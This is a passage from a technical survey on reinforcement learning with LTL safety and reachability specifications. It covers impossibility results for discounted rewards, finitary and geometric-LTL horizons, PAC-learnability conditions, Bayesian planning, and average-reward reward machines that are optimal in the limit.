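Their theorem concerns reward machines, which are reward functions with a finite memory, such as an automaton with a reward on each transition. In the proof, an agent that has to reach a goal chooses between two actions. The first usually leads straight to the goal but has a small probability of causing permanent failure. The second leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability at each step.

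When both small probabilities are zero, the first action always succeeds and the second never does, so a correct reward must give the first a higher return by some margin. When both are slightly above zero, the second action reaches the goal with probability 1 and the first no longer does. But if the probabilities are small enough, the returns change by less than the margin, because the agent almost certainly stays in the waiting room for the first t steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after that adds at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). The first action therefore still has the higher return, although it is now the worse choice.

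The theorem applies when the designer has to choose the reward and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities, and the same choice has to work for all of them. It doesn't rule out turning an LTL specification into rewards for one known environment, such as the robot's original map, where a suitable reward may be easy to find. The theorem also requires that the environment itself stay unchanged. But it covers rewards with unlimited memory and, because the designer can rescale rewards, penalties of any finite size. Alur and colleagues prove it for reaching a goal and state that a simple modification covers safety.

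A second theorem covers the case where the designer may also modify the environment, for instance by adding a state as Hahn and colleagues do. It rules out only robust translations from safety to discounted reward, meaning those in which a nearly optimal return always implies a nearly optimal probability of satisfying the specification. The theorem assumes that each step in the modified environment uses at most one step in the original, but the result extends to any fixed number of steps.

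Small errors in the transition probabilities change a discounted return only slightly, but they can reverse the ranking of policies by safety. Suppose waiting never fails and jumping always fails. With errors of 0.001, an agent may estimate that waiting fails with probability 0.001 per step and that jumping succeeds with probability 0.001. Under G ¬h, waiting then appears certain to fail eventually, so the agent chooses to jump.

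### Shortening the horizon

One way to recover the guarantee is to make the specification finitary. Yang and colleagues show how to learn to satisfy such formulas. Their method gives an undiscounted reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, then applies a known algorithm for tasks of H steps. For a given automaton, the amount of experience required grows at most polynomially with H.

A deadline inside the formula doesn't always make it finitary. "Reach the goal within 30 steps, without touching the hazard first" is finitary. "Visit the charging station at least once every 90 steps" is a safety property, but it is finitary only if the mission also has an end. If ε is one in a million, pulling the wrong lever throughout a 10,000-step mission carries a 1% risk of failure. An algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01 may accept this risk, which is reasonable if the robot stops after 10,000 steps but not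 if it continues indefinitely.

Discounted versions of the logic shorten the horizon gradually. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. If G ¬h expires with probability 0.001 at each step, it covers about 1,000 steps on average. If the robot that pulls the wrong lever has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching h at each step, it then satisfies G ¬h with probability about 0.999, compared with 0 under ordinary LTL.

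*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition that is sufficient, but not necessary, for an objective to be PAC-learnable. An objective assigns a score to each infinite run, and the condition is that the objective is uniformly continuous. This means that for every tolerance, there is a number H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. The algorithm can then cut each run off after H steps, complete it arbitrarily, and treat the completed run's score as a reward at step H. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, it can compute H.

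Satisfaction of G ¬h fails this test, because two runs can agree for a million steps and then receive scores of 1 and 0. Discounted reward machines, geometric LTL, and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues at fixed discount factors all pass. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the returns of two runs that share their first 917 steps differ by at most 0.01. If rewards instead span a range of 1,000, the runs must share their first 1,604 steps to guarantee the same bound. A much larger penalty therefore makes the agent look somewhat further ahead, but still only a finite number of steps.

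Yang and colleagues write that their proof also applies to the scheme of Hahn and colleagues. This seems wrong for the version described earlier, which doesn't discount the time before acceptance. In the lever environments, a policy's value under that scheme equals its satisfaction probability for every ζ, so the lower bound on N applies unchanged. The same is true of eventual discounting, apart from a constant factor. Since neither scheme gives more reward for arriving early, no finite horizon determines a run's score.

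### Knowing more about the environment

Designers who want to keep the infinite horizon can assume a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. If the limit is 0.01, a possible failure has less than a 5% chance of staying unseen in 299 tries of the action that causes it. If the limit is one in a million, the same confidence takes about 3 million tries. The robust shields described earlier need similar knowledge.

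Other algorithms assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. In the lever environments, that knowledge would immediately identify the correct lever. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists other quantities that guarantees have depended on, such as the time the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, and notes that they are typically unknown too. Yang and colleagues also describe a weaker, "best-effort" guarantee from a 2019 algorithm, which returns a policy and a bound on how far it is from optimal, but the bound may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

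Some knowledge of what can happen may be enough, even without knowing how likely it is. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) links safety over an infinite run to robustly invariant sets, which the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. Under the paper's conditions, a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state exactly when the safe region contains a nonempty robustly invariant set.

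For a finite environment under a fixed policy, the reason is that the robot would eventually slip into the hazard if it could do so from every set of states in which it might settle. The goal cell in the lever environments is a robustly invariant set, since the robot can't leave it. A designer who knows such a set only has to estimate the probability of reaching it without failing first.

A Bayesian agent replaces firm assumptions with a belief about the transition probabilities. In the method of Hau and Abate, the agent starts from a prior belief, updates it after every step, and simulates future steps in models drawn from the current belief. It looks for the action that is best on average over that belief, but doesn't require a good result in every possible environment. The method has no PAC theorem. It also doesn't remove the problem with the levers, because a robot that starts with the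 same belief about both and has pulled each equally often without effect still has no reason to prefer one.

Planning with a belief can reduce the number of training episodes an agent needs. On a slippery 10-by-10 grid, where the task was to visit two places in order and avoid unsafe cells, the Bayesian agent satisfied the specification in 99.4% of tests after 75 training episodes, compared with 96.8% after 125 for a model-free agent. In a cautious version, the agent switched to its second choice if the model predicted too high a risk on the next step. This reduced violations over 40 episodes from 21.5 to 18.7, or about 13%, but the spread between runs was almost as large as the difference. The caution had not helped after 10 episodes, presumably because the model was still poor. Even then, nearly half of the 40 training episodes in the cautious version ended in a violation.

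### Correct in the limit

An algorithm may also be guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually, with no bound on how long this takes. Average reward suits this kind of guarantee better than discounted reward because it doesn't favour early steps. For G ¬h, Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 at every step before a failure and 0 afterwards. The long-run average is 1 for a run that never fails and 0 for any other run, so a policy's expected average reward equals its probability of satisfying G ¬h. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or discount factor.

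They prove that, for GF a, no reward machine that reads only the labels works in every environment, because such a machine can't value rare and frequent visits to a equally. They leave open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a machine can succeed for every LTL formula, without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The average-reward method with resets described earlier covers only formulas without bad prefixes.

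The reward needs some memory of past moves. In an example from Le and colleagues, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits once and then drives on forever earns the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because a single visit doesn't affect the average.

Their reward machine tracks the automaton state and records every transition observed in the run. It uses these transitions to compute the regions where the agent could apparently stay forever and satisfy the formula, and it assigns one action to each state in them. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it follows these actions. If it deviates, it receives 0 until it discovers a new transition. If a new transition shows that a region isn't closed, the machine recalculates.

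Suppose the formula is G ¬h and the robot keeps pulling the wrong lever. As long as nothing happens, the start cell looks like a place where the robot can stay forever, so it soon receives 1 per step. When the lever moves it to the hazard, the reward drops to 0 for good. The long-run average is therefore 0, as it should be. But if ε is one in a million, the robot will typically have collected hundreds of thousands of points before a drop in reward shows that the lever is wrong.

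The translation is also robust in the sense above, since a policy whose average reward is within τ of the best possible has a satisfaction probability within τ of the best possible. This doesn't contradict the theorem about robust translations, because average reward is sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. But the machine can be very large, because recording which of 30 possible transitions have occurred may take more than a billion memory states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

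Le and colleagues learn from average rewards by solving a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, they run a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k, and failure probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Le and colleagues prove that, from some round onward, every policy the algorithm outputs is optimal.

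Nobody can tell from the training data when that round has come. In the lever environments, with the simple reward for G ¬h and ε at one in a million, the tolerance permits the wrong lever through round 100 and excludes it afterward. If ε is one in a billion, excluding it takes about 1,000 rounds. A designer who doesn't know ε can't tell which round is late enough, and so can't use this guarantee to certify a robot before deployment.

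*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* presents another method that is optimal in the limit. In each stage, the method refines its estimates of the unknown parameters and computes a policy from cautious estimates of the transition probabilities. Each stage has its own PAC guarantee. The method also applies to LTL tasks, because they can be reduced to reaching a set of states.
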